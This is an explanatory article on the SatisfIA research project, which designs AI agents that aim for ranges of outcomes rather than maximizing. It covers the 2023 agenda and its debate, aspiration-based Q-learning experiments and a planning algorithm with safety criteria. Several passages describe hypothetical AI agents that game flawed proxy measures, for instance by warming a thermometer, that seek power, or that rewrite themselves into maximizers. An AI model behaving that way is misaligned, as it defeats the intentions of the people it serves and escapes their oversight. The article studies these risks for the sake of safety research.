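# The SatisfIA project: Jobst Heitzig's research on AI agents that do not maximize

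## Why Heitzig began work on non-maximizing agents in 2023

SatisfIA is a research project on AI agents that pursue goals without maximizing anything. Its agents aim to keep chosen quantities, such as a temperature or a cost, within a range that a person has declared acceptable. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany, leads the project, and part-time volunteers do much of the work.

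The project began in PIK's FutureLab on Game Theory and Networks of Interacting Agents, which PIK ran jointly with the climate-policy institute MCC and which took up AI safety in 2023. Heitzig came to AI safety from other fields. PIK's short CV, *Dr. Jobst Heitzig* (2026), lists a doctorate in mathematics from Hannover, jobs at the German statistical office and a development bank, and a senior research post at PIK since 2010, with publications on voting methods, climate coalitions and power grids. He co-led the FutureLab from 2019 to 2024 and now leads a working group that continues part of its research. PIK describes this group as willing to replace expected utility maximization, the standard account of rational choice in economics, with other decision principles, so its doubts about maximizing extend beyond AI.

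In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Jobst Heitzig*, Heitzig says he worked on climate and sustainability until 2023 but was frustrated that a vast academic literature had led to so little collective action. He looked for a field where his efforts might have more effect. Game theory, social choice theory and formal ethics seemed to him a natural preparation for AI safety.

### Agents, rewards and maximizers

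In this literature, an agent is a machine, such as a household robot, that receives observations and picks actions. Researchers usually model its surroundings as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the environment is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, and the model gives the probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) of each possible next state *s*′. Each step also has a numerical reward, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the whole task, often with later rewards counting for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error, searching for the policy with the highest expected return. An agent that chooses its actions by searching for the highest expected return is a maximizer.

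An agent's reward is only a proxy for what somebody wants. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and a maximizer pushes its target as far as it can. Heitzig likes to illustrate this with a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which people care about several attributes of the world but the agent's reward covers only some of them. The maximizer reduces the attributes the reward leaves out in order to raise the ones it covers. In a comment collected on his forum profile, *Jobst Heitzig (vodle.it)*, Heitzig wrote that if the agent stopped at a moderate score, it would exploit the neglected attributes less and people would end up much better off.

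Researchers had already proposed alternatives to full maximization. Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting any option that reaches a set threshold. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2015, ranks the actions in some base distribution, such as the things a person might ordinarily do, and picks at random among the best-scoring few per cent. Heitzig still counts the quantilizer as an optimizer, because it optimizes a modified reward. The mathematics supports this view, since a quantilizer that draws from the top tenth gets the highest expected score possible without making any action more than ten times as likely as it is in the base distribution.

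### The argument of June 2023

On 18 June 2023 Heitzig posted a short agenda for the group on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by evidence and argument. He revised it for the last time in April 2024. Its case against maximization starts from five beliefs:

1. Nobody wants the world to end up in a state of very low welfare.
2. A powerful AI agent can bring about such a state if it optimizes an objective that is not almost perfectly aligned with welfare.
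3. AI systems can become powerful, either because people hand them power or because they are capable enough to gain it.
4. Highly capable agents will arrive soon enough to matter.
5. Nobody can specify and formalize welfare well enough. Welfare theorists have tried for centuries and still disagree, and ordinary people disagree even more.

Heitzig reasons that if welfare is hard to formalize, nobody can make sure that an agent optimizes something almost perfectly aligned with it. It is also unclear whether people can keep AI systems from becoming powerful, or would want to. He therefore concludes that powerful AI agents must be prevented from optimizing any objective at all. This requires a different agent design, and Heitzig thought too few people were working on one.

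The argument is valid as a precaution, and it depends mostly on the fifth belief. Centuries of disagreement among theorists are good evidence that nobody will write down a correct formula for welfare, but weaker evidence against an objective that a machine learns from human behaviour and holds with some uncertainty, which is how several other researchers hope to avoid the problem. Heitzig's conclusion requires the learned objective to fail as well, and he does not argue for that separately in the post. The second belief concerns what optimizing agents *can* do. How likely they are to do it depends on how far the objective is off and how much power the agent has, and Heitzig gives no figure for either.

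Heitzig also concluded that no agent, human or artificial, should acquire too much power, because a powerful, misaligned agent can cause great harm even if it doesn't optimize anything and isn't especially clever. He expanded this part after a commenter pressed him on it, and clarified that he considers giving up optimization necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

The agenda offers readers who like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics six "laws of non-optimizing", listed in strict order of priority. The first forbids an agent to try to optimize its behaviour by any metric. The others require it to avoid harm, stop other agents from breaking the first two laws, do what the people affected would collectively decide, cooperate, and protect and improve itself. Heitzig uses the laws as a rough guide and did not try to formalize them. The fourth law, on collective decisions, is the reason the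 agenda also includes separate work on how AI training should combine feedback from people who disagree.

"Optimize" here means trying to find the maximum or minimum of a given function, whether exactly or approximately, globally or locally. Making something better than it was counts only as "improving". Much of the later argument depended on whether that distinction holds.

### Aspirations and satisficing

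An aspiration is a goal stated as a value or range that some quantity should reach, with no preference for more. *SatisfIA*, the project's call for volunteers at the online programme AI Safety Camp, gives the example of a butler. The owner asks for 100 to 150 ml of tea at 70 to 80°C, made within ten minutes, for at most a dollar's worth of resources, with at least a 95% chance of success. A maximizing butler's task would be to make as much tea as possible, as fast and cheaply as possible, with the highest possible probability. The project's website gives a larger-scale example of an AI system that manages the climate, with the task of keeping warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP.

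Usually only one policy, or a handful of nearly equivalent ones, maximizes a function, whereas many policies can meet a goal such as making an acceptable cup of tea. The team wants to choose among those acceptable policies one that is safe by some general standard, for example one that changes little else in the house.

The team distinguishes aspiration-based agents from satisficers. A satisficer still has an objective function on which more is better, but it stops looking once the score is good enough. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a later summary of the research, explains the difference in terms of expected values. A satisficing agent has to make the expected total at least as large as some number, so a plan that maximizes the total still qualifies. An aspiration-based agent has to make the expected total equal to the number, or within an interval. For example, a butler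 told to make at least 100 ml of tea could flood the kitchen and still be following its instructions, but an instruction to make 100 to 150 ml would rule that out.

Heitzig's terminology has changed more than his idea. In the 2023 comments he described an agent that books a flight within a given price and travel time, with given safety equipment, and called this satisficing. The Future of Life Institute's profile describes him as "exploring multi-criterion satisficing" in the same years. The order given to the butler sets a minimum and a maximum for volume and temperature, but limits time, cost and the chance of success on one side only, so it allows tea in the shortest possible time.

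The website also gives Goodhart's law as the reason for rejecting satisficing, but here the team overstates what the design can do. A range for the measured temperature is still a target on a measure, and an agent could meet it by warming the thermometer. Aspirations help by removing the incentive to push a flawed measure ever further, but they do not make the measure less flawed.

An agent can hit a target on average and still behave in extreme ways. Suppose that the lowest expected total it can achieve is *m* and the highest is *M*. It can reach any expected value *E* in between by following the maximizing policy with probability (*E* − *m*)/(*M* − *m*) and the minimizing policy otherwise. The team gives the example of an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate, as measured by global mean temperature, that randomizes between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse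 effect. With invented numbers, if the ice age is 5 degrees too cold and the greenhouse 20 degrees too hot, an 80% chance of the ice age and a 20% chance of the greenhouse meet the aspiration exactly. An aspiration therefore determines which policies count as successful, and safety has to depend on how the agent chooses among them.

### The debate under the agenda

The agenda drew 26 comments, including Heitzig's replies. Yonatan Cale, one of the people Heitzig thanks in the post, doubted that an agent that optimizes nothing is a coherent idea. Cale had been persuaded by videos by Robert Miles, who explains AI safety to a general audience. The objection rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which says that if an agent's preferences among gambles obey a few consistency axioms, the agent chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. An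 agent that breaks the axioms might trade in a circle and end up with less than it had. Since a competent agent would not let that happen, Cale thought it more useful to ask which utility function such an agent maximizes.

Heitzig accepted that any deterministic program can be described as maximizing some function, but denied that this matters. If a program *P* turns an input *x* into an output *y*, one can define a function *f*(*x*, *y*) that equals 1 when *y* is what *P* returns for *x*, and 0 otherwise. *P* then does exactly what a maximizer of *f* would do, but only because someone constructed *f* afterwards to fit it. Similarly, one may be able to construct a reward for which an agent's learned policy is optimal, although the learning process never searched for an optimum. Heitzig wants to avoid agents that choose by maximizing, not agents whose behavior is merely equivalent to a maximizer's.

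This reply succeeds because a function of that kind exists for a thermostat as much as for a paperclip factory, so its existence is no evidence of danger. Heitzig could have gone further, because an agent with an aspiration for an expected value does not fit the theorem at all. An agent that must achieve an expected total of 5 accepts a sure 5 or a fair coin toss between 0 and 10, but rejects a sure 0 and a sure 10. No utility function over outcomes fits those choices, because the coin toss would need a higher expected utility than either of its prizes, and its expected utility is the average of theirs.

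Exploitation remains a concern, however. Heitzig pointed out that people with inconsistent preferences lose money in such trades only if they always act on their preferences like an automaton. This is a fair defence of people, but a weaker one for software with a fixed decision rule. Cale had also remarked that a person with access to their own code would want to edit out such weaknesses, and the participants in the thread never settled whether a capable AI system would do the same.

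Cale's source, Miles, had a narrower objection to satisficers. As Heitzig understood it, Miles assumes that an agent told to reach a threshold will maximize the probability of reaching it, and so will still be optimizing. Another commenter, Seth, gave the standard example of an agent that wants only a billion paperclips but might still eliminate humanity to improve its odds of getting them. Heitzig answered that the client gives his agents an interval for the expected return, and any policy whose expected return falls inside it is acceptable. If the goal is an event that either happens or does not, the client has to specify a probability of success well below 100%, so that fulfilling the aspiration does not become an optimization problem "through the backdoor".

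This answers the objection at the level of design, provided that the probability has an upper limit. The butler's "at least 95%" has no upper limit, so an agent that pushed its chance of success towards certainty would still satisfy it. A range of 95 to 98% would fix this, but the owner would then be asking for a butler that occasionally fails on purpose, which is easier to accept when the task is making tea than when it is surgery.

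Seth's main objection was that a highly competent agent whose goals differ from ours is dangerous whether or not it maximizes. He argued that a world made up of 10% paperclips and 90% other things nobody cares about is no better than one that is all paperclips. Heitzig replied that humanity might survive the loss of a tenth of the world, but in Seth's example the other nine tenths are lost too. Heitzig's request for a proof was a stronger reply. Seth had appealed to instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will all find it useful to gain power and resources. Heitzig agreed that power would be useful to a non-maximizer, but he had yet to see a formal argument that such an agent is as likely as a maximizer to seek it.

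He added that human goals conflict, so no AI system can have goals that match everyone's. This rules out perfect alignment with all of humanity, but Seth was not asking for that and suggested aiming for the goals that humans share. By the end, Seth conceded that a non-maximizer probably improves the odds and blamed unbounded goals for much of the danger, but he objected to any plan that gambles with humanity's future. Neither of them had evidence on how often an agent with a bounded goal would seek power, and the question stayed open.

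Others worried about usefulness. One commenter asked whether an AI system that may not optimize would refuse to look for the cheapest flight from London to New York. Heitzig was comfortable with a program that only finds the flight, but less comfortable with an agent that books it without checking whether the cheapest option is a propeller plane that the passenger has to fly. The commenter then suspected that repeated improvement is just local optimization. Heitzig gave a counterexample: scores of 1 − 1/*n* rise at every step and approach 1, even if the function being scored has no upper limit. The commenter accepted the point. No one answered a more practical complaint, that a customer who asks for a fare under $500 will be annoyed to get one at $499 when an equally good flight costs $400.

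Heitzig disagreed that his agents would be weak. Because a proxy diverges from the real goal at the extreme, he expected a policy that does not maximize the proxy to achieve more of the real goal. He said in the thread that the group would test this in example environments and report later that year. The first learning experiments, described in *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, came from a two-month internship he supervised.

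## From an internship to a volunteer team, 2023 to 2024

Clément Dumas did that internship in the summer of 2023, in the final year of a bachelor's degree. It was his first project in reinforcement learning. His page, *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning*, lists three outputs: a blog post with the main ideas and results, a longer academic report, and code that adds the new algorithms to Stable Baselines3, an open-source library of standard reinforcement learning methods. The report, *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023), came first, in August 2023. In it, Dumas set out to show that one can turn a maximizing learner into an agent that aims for a set amount of reward.

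Dumas writes this amount as the Hebrew letter ℵ (aleph). The August report uses the name "ℵ-satisficer" for the agent. By the October post, *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, Dumas and Heitzig had renamed it "ℵ-aspiring". The new name avoids confusion with satisficers, which have only a minimum to reach. In an orchard where the reward is the number of apples, an ℵ-aspiring agent harvests ℵ apples on average.

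The post also cites an older objection by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong that a satisficer able to modify itself can easily reach its threshold by becoming a maximizer. An agent that has to average ℵ gains nothing from this, since it would overshoot unless ℵ were the maximum. It could still get other systems to maximize on its behalf, a problem that the team later acknowledged and left outside the project's scope.

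### Q-learning with a target

Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table of numbers *Q*(*s*, *a*), each an estimate of the return the agent will get if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one. After each step it sees a reward *r* and a new state *s*′, and computes a target

*y* = *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

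where the maximum runs over the next actions *a*′, and γ, a number up to 1, makes later rewards count for less. It then moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) a small part of the way towards *y*. Under certain conditions on the size of these moves, the table converges to the true values of the best policy. A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network, which can handle far more states.

Dumas changed the rule for choosing actions. If some action's estimate equals the aspiration, the agent takes it. Otherwise it randomizes between the two actions whose estimates are just above and just below the aspiration. Suppose three actions have estimates of 2, 5 and 9 and the aspiration is 6. The agent takes the third action with probability (6 − 5)/(9 − 5), or one quarter, and the second action the rest of the time, which gives 6 on average. This is already milder than randomizing between the best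 and the worst policy, as in the example of the ice age and the runaway greenhouse.

The agent also needs an aspiration for every step, and Dumas tried several ways of setting it. The simplest fixes a number λ between 0 and 1 and always aims for the point that lies a fraction λ of the way from the worst available action to the best. This only requires replacing the maximum in the Q-learning target with the intermediate value, and another intern proved that the estimates then converge for every λ. But one can't tell from λ alone how much reward the agent will get. In one of Dumas's examples, the agent must first choose to enter a state where it can earn up to 20. With λ at one half, it enters half of the time and then earns 10 on average, so its expected return is 5, a quarter of the maximum. In general, the expected return in this example is 20λ². An agent with λ below 1 will not fully maximize,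 but it might come close enough to exploit a flawed reward.

Dumas therefore let the user set ℵ for the whole task and made the agent update it along the way. The obvious method, which Dumas calls a hard update, is to subtract what the agent has just received, so an ℵ of 10 becomes 6 after the agent receives 4. Dumas showed how this can fail. In his example, ℵ starts at 10 and the agent's first action yields either 15 or 1, with equal probability. After receiving 15, the agent would need to lose 5, which is impossible, so it ends with 15. After receiving 1, it collects another 9 and ends with 10. It therefore averages 12.5 instead of 10.

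His alternative, aspiration rescaling, keeps the aspiration within reach. For each action, the agent estimates two extra numbers: what it would get on average if it took the worst option in the next state, and what it would get if it took the best. It works out what fraction of the way from the lower number to the higher one its target for the action lies, then aims for the same fraction in whichever state it reaches. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a state where the agent can still get between 0 and 10 or to one where it can get between 0 and 20. On average, the action is worth between 0 and 15. A target of 6 is 40% of the way up that range, so the agent will aim for 4 in the poorer state and 8 in the richer one, which are both feasible and average 6.

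The proof in Dumas's report takes only a few lines because averages are linear. Moving up by the same fraction in every possible next state moves the average up by that fraction. The result holds if the agent's estimates are exact.

The result also applies only to averages. One of the two authors explained to a commenter under the post that the agent is indifferent to the probability of harvesting exactly ℵ apples. Over many tasks, its results will average out to the target, provided that returns are bounded and that luck in one task is sufficiently independent of luck in another. This is reasonable for a household robot with thousands of errands, but it offers little for a task that happens once, such as fixing the climate.

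### What the experiments found

Dumas tested the neural-network versions in three small environments:

- **A repeated multi-armed bandit.** For a fixed number of rounds the agent picks one of several arms, as on a row of slot machines. Each arm pays its own average amount plus random noise.
- **Boat racing.** On a small grid, the agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the arrow's direction and loses 1 point for any other move.
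- **An empty room.** The agent has to turn and walk to a green square in the far corner. Reaching it pays 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), and running out of time pays nothing.

He scaled the rewards so that the maximizing policy earns 1. Most results are averages over ten training runs, with 100 test episodes each.

With a fixed λ, the return in the bandit rose in a straight line, as the theory predicts when actions affect only the reward and not the next state. In boat racing the curve looked quadratic. In the empty room it also looked roughly quadratic, but it was noisy and dropped at λ = 1, where the agent is supposed to maximize. Ordinary DQN was also unstable in that room, and Dumas had no time to tune it, so the room is a poor test of aspirations.

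Rescaling did worse than plain subtraction, even though only rescaling has the proof. Early in training the estimates were wrong, so the agent rescaled its aspiration wrongly and adopted a poor strategy, then got stuck with it as it explored less. In the bandit, it underestimated what it could achieve. Dumas added a correction for this, but the agent then began each episode by maximizing, overshot its target, and later learned to compensate by avoiding rewards towards the end.

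To compare the two updates, he added a setting ρ that blends them, from 0 for pure subtraction to 1 for pure rescaling. He tested each configuration on ten aspirations. Only small values of ρ worked well. Another setting, meant to stop the agent from swinging between near-maximal and near-minimal behaviour, had no predictable effect.

Dumas's explanation is convincing. A maximizer only needs to rank its actions correctly. If two actions are worth 8 and 10 but the agent estimates them at 0.8 and 1, it still picks the better one. An agent aiming for 9 needs accurate values, and those estimates would make 9 seem out of reach. Subtraction tolerates errors better because it uses the rewards the agent has actually received, so the agent can detect that it has collected too much and stop. Rescaling ignores the last reward and depends entirely on the estimates. It also requires the agent to learn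 three sets of estimates at once, which influence one another and the policy that generates the data.

The agents' usual error in these experiments was to underestimate what they could achieve, and this matters for safety. In Dumas's procedure, an agent that believes every action falls short of its aspiration takes the best one it can find. An agent that underestimates what it can achieve therefore acts as a maximizer, which is the behaviour Heitzig wanted to rule out.

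Near the end of the internship, Dumas and Heitzig found a design that eases both problems. They first train two agents, one with a low λ and one with a higher λ, and use their estimates as the lower and upper bounds for rescaling. The two agents don't depend on each other, so training is more stable, and the user can change ℵ without retraining. Setting the higher λ below 1 also limits how far the agent can go towards maximizing. The design doesn't specify how the agent picks among the combinations of actions that meet its aspiration. The report suggests using safety criteria, an idea that became central to the project.

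This version gave the best evidence for rescaling. After 100,000 training steps in the bandit and in boat racing, both agents had settled on their final behaviour, but their estimates were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling performed as well as subtraction, which had gained nothing from the extra training, in both environments. This version still failed in the empty room. Dumas suspected that the low agent mostly learned about the corner where it lingered and the high agent about the route to the exit, so neither had good estimates for the other's part of the room. He proposed training both on the states the combined agent visits, but the internship ended before he could test this.

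The post describes the results as promising in bandits and inadequate in more complex settings, and the report concludes that the method was too unstable to replace a maximizing one. Dumas measured only how close the agent came to its target reward. He did not compare that reward with a separate true goal, so the experiments couldn't test Heitzig's June prediction that an agent that stops short of maximizing a proxy achieves more of what people actually want.

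### From learning to planning

Dumas planned to improve the learning algorithms, try others, and move on to Atari games and environments with several agents. Heitzig chose a different route. According to *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, he and Dumas had run into problems that had more to do with the learning algorithms than with the aspiration-based policies they wanted to study. Heitzig also discussed the work at the 2023 Virtual AI Safety Unconference (VAISU), an online meeting whose participants set the programme, and at FAR Labs, a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, commented on the work.

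"Safe by design" proposals also influenced him. These are proposals to build AI systems whose important properties people can verify in advance, instead of training a system first and testing it afterwards. One is the Open Agency Architecture of David Dalrymple, known online as davidad. As Heitzig describes it, some form of human jury has to approve the AI system's plans.

Heitzig then switched to planning. A planning agent uses a world model, which gives the probability of each outcome of each action, to calculate the consequences of its options instead of discovering them by trial and error. He took the planning algorithms from *agentmodels.org*, an online textbook on modelling agents as computer programs, and adapted them to aspirations.

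The team's reasons are partly practical. A given model simplifies the mathematics and makes it possible to study how an agent should decide before dealing with how it learns. The team points out that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning also begins with known models and turns to learning only in its sixth chapter. The other reason is safety. The team's working assumption is that people have to write the decision algorithm themselves rather than let it emerge from training, because otherwise nobody can be sure that the agent hasn't learned to maximize something. The agent's world model may still be learned, but the agent can't be a single large neural network. The team concedes that systems based on language models are not yet modular in the way it wants.

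The project shifted gradually from reinforcement learning to planning. In his call for volunteers of 11 November 2023, *SatisfIA*, Heitzig still promised mostly variants of reinforcement learning. But the skills he wanted included WebPPL, the programming language of *agentmodels.org*, so he probably had planning in mind by then. By April 2024 the team was describing planning as its focus.

The team judged that planning "worked much better", which isn't surprising, since the planner didn't have to learn the numbers that Dumas's agents had failed to learn. But the learning algorithms alone weren't to blame for the earlier trouble. An agent with an aspiration needs accurate values wherever they come from, and a planner with a wrong world model will misjudge what is feasible just as a badly trained learner does. Heitzig had good reason to put this problem aside while he worked out the decision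 rule, but it will return in the real world, where an agent will have to learn its model.

### The volunteers

The November call was for AI Safety Camp, where volunteers join a research lead's project part-time for about three months. Pochinkov (2023), in *AISC 2024*, summarized the 29 projects. Heitzig was looking for three people for SatisfIA, number 21 on the list, with applications due by 1 December. He wanted a team that knew reinforcement learning and probability theory and could program agents, simulate them in test environments, and form hypotheses about their behaviour and then try to prove or disprove them. He also wanted help with writing. The camp ran from about mid-January to mid-April 2024, with 159 participants across all its projects and a staff of two.

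The project grew well beyond three people. By the spring of 2024, before that year's summer round opened in June, it had joined SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. According to *Announcing SPAR Summer 2024* (2024), SPAR matches mentors with less experienced researchers for three-month projects. More interns came from the écoles normales supérieures, a group of highly selective French universities, and Heitzig gave a talk on his wider agenda at the one in Paris.

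In spring 2024 about a dozen people were giving the project a few hours a week each. The undated project website, SatisfIA, lists about 15 volunteers working part-time in overlapping sub-teams of two or three. For comparison, *AI Safety Camp 10* (2024), the announcement of the following year's camp, specifies a commitment of at least ten hours a week for each member. If "a few hours" means three to five, a dozen volunteers, who also needed coordinating, together did the work of one full-time researcher, or perhaps one and a half.

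The website names twelve members. Heitzig managed the project and worked on the overall theory and on how an agent should adjust its goals over time. Bob Jacobs, a student of moral science in Ghent, and Simon Fischer, an independent AI safety researcher, also worked on the theory. Fischer and Krystal Maughan, a PhD student, covered information theory, which the team uses to define safety criteria. Planning now came first, but several members still worked on learning. Maughan and Vladimir Ivanov, a master's student in computer science, worked on deep learning. Ariel Kwiatkowski, an AI researcher, and Sai Joseph, a master's student at Northeastern University, worked on deep reinforcement learning. Joss Oliver, an AI safety researcher, worked on reinforcement learning in general.

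The other four are Simon Dima, a master's student at the École Normale Supérieure; the engineers Martin Kunev and Massimo Redaelli; and Will Petillo, a video game developer who had earlier interviewed Heitzig about non-maximizing agents on his YouTube channel. Dumas, who had helped start the research, is not on the list.

Fischer had already worked on a related question with a different AI Safety Camp team. In a June 2023 report, listed on the LessWrong topic page *Mild optimization*, they looked for reasons why uncertainty about a goal should make an agent optimize less hard. They concluded that an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true goal should still maximize expected utility, but that the outcome can depend heavily on its initial beliefs, and that wrong ones can do harm. This partly fills a gap in Heitzig's June 2023 argument, which had not dealt separately with agents that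 learn their objective and remain uncertain about it. Such an agent is safe to the extent that its initial beliefs are good, and nobody has a reliable way to check them.

The project had little funding beyond Heitzig's post at PIK. AI Safety Camp could not do much for the volunteers because, after the 2024 round, its stipend fund was empty or nearly empty and its organizers had raised just enough to pay themselves for one more camp. The SatisfIA website describes the team as "currently looking for funding". No later grant to the project is publicly known as of December 2026, although a small grant to an individual volunteer could easily have gone unannounced.

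## The planning algorithm, posts and code of spring 2024

The team published its planning work as a sequence of posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites for AI safety research. The sequence, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs [Aspiration-based designs]*, has five parts: an informal introduction, the basic algorithm, a post on safety criteria, an outlook, and an appendix with two more models of the damage that misaligned optimization can do. Heitzig posted the algorithm and the outlook, *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* (Heitzig, 2024), on 28 April 2024. The outlook is a short teaser on complex environments. Bob Jacobs's introduction, *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction* (Jacobs, 2024), which Simon Dima probably co-wrote, followed on 29 April.

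In the introduction, the team says it is still exploring, has no clear conclusions and disagrees internally about its findings. It asks readers to accept several working hypotheses for the sake of argument. The main one, as in Heitzig's agenda, is that nobody should let a highly capable agent maximize any function of the state or history of the world. To rule this out, people have to hard-code the decision algorithm and keep it separate from the world model. The team also assumes that some general safety criteria, such as how much an action changes the environment, have little to do with particular human values. It wants provable guarantees about the agent's behaviour, and calculations that proceed step by step, because the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

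As an exception to the ban on maximizing, the agent may optimize functions of its own policy, such as how random the policy is, because these don't rank states of the world.

### How the agent plans

The agent's goal concerns an evaluation metric, a quantity it tracks but doesn't try to maximize. The team's main example is a household robot that shops for apples, with the number of apples in stock as the metric. Each change in the stock is a Delta, and the sum of the Deltas over one shopping trip is the Total. The household eats about 21 apples a week and wants five in reserve, so when it has *x* apples left, it asks the robot for an expected Total of 26 − *x*.

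Before it acts, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected Totals it can still reach from each state *s*, here called *L*(*s*) and *U*(*s*). It works backwards from the end of the task, where both are zero. For an action *a*, the upper value is

*U*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × [Delta + *U*(*s*′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. *U*(*s*) is the largest of these values over all actions. The lower values follow from the same formula with *L* in place of *U* and the smallest value in place of the largest. Each state and each action now has a feasibility interval.

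The algorithm in *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, 2024) then repeats four steps until the task ends:

1. **Clip.** For each action, the agent asks what it would aim for if it took that action. If the current aspiration lies in the action's interval, the answer is the aspiration itself. Otherwise it is the nearest end of the interval.
2. **Choose two candidates.** The agent picks an under-achieving action, whose clipped aspiration is at or below the current one, and an over-achieving action, whose clipped aspiration is at or above it.
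3. **Mix.** It randomizes between the two so that their aspirations average out to the current one.
4. **Rescale.** It takes the action, sees which state results and moves its aspiration to the same relative position in that state's interval, as in Dumas's aspiration rescaling.

Suppose the robot's goal is to get 2.5 apples on average. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take the bus. Walking always gets it there before closing time, while the bus does so with a probability of 2/3. At the market, it can buy one or two packs of three apples.

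| Action | Feasibility interval | Aspiration after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

If the robot picks staying at home and walking as its candidates, it has to walk with probability 2.5/3, or 5/6, and stay at home with probability 1/6. When it walks, it arrives with an aspiration of 3 and buys one pack.

If the robot picks the bus as the over-achieving action, it takes the bus for certain, because the bus already has an aspiration of exactly 2.5, a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. The new aspiration is 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, if the bus arrives in time, and 0 if it is late. The average is still 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5. At the market, the robot then buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise.

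Clipping avoids the needless randomness that rescaling introduces. The team gives the example of an agent that can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and wants one in total. If it rescaled its aspiration for each action, it would toss a coin on both days, and half the time it would end up with none or two. With clipping, it buys an apple on the second day only if it didn't buy one on the first, so it always ends up with one.

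### What the proof guarantees

The agent achieves its aspiration exactly, in expectation, whenever the aspiration lies in the feasibility interval of the starting state. The proof works backwards from the end of the task, where the claim holds because nothing remains to be gained. At each earlier step, rescaling makes the Deltas and new aspirations average out to the aspiration for the action, as Dumas had shown, and the mixing probability makes the aspirations for the two candidate actions average out to the current aspiration. So if the claim holds for every possible next state, it also holds for the current one, and therefore all the way back to the start.

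The guarantee requires the world model to predict the transitions correctly. The model must also have finitely many states and no cycles, meaning the agent never returns to a state it has left. The no-cycles condition isn't very restrictive, because a state can include the time. The team also expects the proof to extend to cycles and endless tasks with some extra work. A correct world model is much harder to obtain outside a toy environment.

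The proof also works for any choice of candidates in step 2, so it does not show that the agent behaves safely. The climate agent that randomizes between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect satisfies the same guarantee. The team considered having the agent toss a weighted coin at every step instead of once at the start. With the right weight, this would give the right average, but the agent would take an extreme action at every step.

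Even the finished algorithm sometimes maximizes. If an action's whole interval lies below the aspiration, clipping assigns the action the top of its interval, and an agent that takes this action has to maximize for the rest of the task. The agent also has to maximize if the client asks for the highest feasible Total. To avoid this, the team suggests calculating the intervals from two more moderate policies instead of the minimizing and maximizing ones, much as Dumas had done with his two separately trained agents, although the agent could then fulfil fewer aspirations.

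### Choosing among acceptable actions

Usually many pairs of candidates meet the aspiration, and the team uses this freedom for safety. The team can increase it by giving the agent an interval to aim for, such as 24 to 28 apples, instead of a single number. An exact target still requires a rather special policy, which the team considers potentially dangerous. The algorithm needs only small changes to handle intervals. It mixes actions by the midpoints of their intervals and never lets an action's aspiration interval be wider than the current one. It then guarantees that the expected Total falls within the interval. If the interval extends to the highest feasible Total, the agent starts out as a satisficer.

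Good criteria for choosing the candidates were hard to find. One proposal is to prefer actions whose own aspiration is close to the current one, which should keep the Total from varying much. In the apple example this favours the bus, whose 2.5 is an exact match, but the criterion doesn't account for the chance that the bus is late. The robot that takes the bus comes home with no apples a third of the time, three half of the time and six a sixth of the time, a variance of 4.25. Mixing walking with staying at home has a variance of only 1.25.

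The team had similar trouble with two measures meant to prevent extreme actions. In its example, an agent has a week to end up with fourteen apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. If the agent keeps its aspiration as close as possible to the middle of the feasibility interval, it harvests six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third, then does nothing for the rest of the week. If it instead keeps each day's change in apples as close as possible to zero, the middle of the available range, it does nothing for four days and then has to harvest two, six and six.

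The team reported that adding the two measures together doesn't help either, because the agent still harvests six apples on the first day. But that calculation omits the scaling in the team's definitions. With the scaling, the agent harvests nothing on the first day, one apple on each of the next three days, two on the fifth, and never more than five in a day, so the sum works better in this example than the team thought. The team is still right more generally that measures based only on the next step can't account for what the agent will have to do later.

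The team doesn't want the agent to follow the safety criteria strictly, whichever ones are used. If the designers have forgotten some aspect of safety, an agent that minimizes the combined measure is again optimizing a misspecified objective. The team therefore recommends a softmin rule, under which the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(−β × loss). The loss is the action's score on the safety criteria, and a higher loss means more danger. With β = 2, an action with a loss of 0 is about seven times as likely to be picked as one with a loss of 1.

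A drawback of this is that even a terrible action keeps some probability of being chosen. If that probability is one in a thousand at each step, the agent has a 63% chance of taking the action at least once in a thousand steps. The team also describes filters that discard high-loss actions before the agent randomizes. A filter seems the better choice for preventing disasters, as long as disastrous actions get a high loss under the criterion used.

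### Disordering potential

The team's main farsighted criterion is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, or if it malfunctioned. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, derive it from Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For an action and a state, the potentials are

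*H*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × [−log *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) + *H*(*s*′)],

*H*(*s*) = log Σ exp *H*(*s*, *a*),

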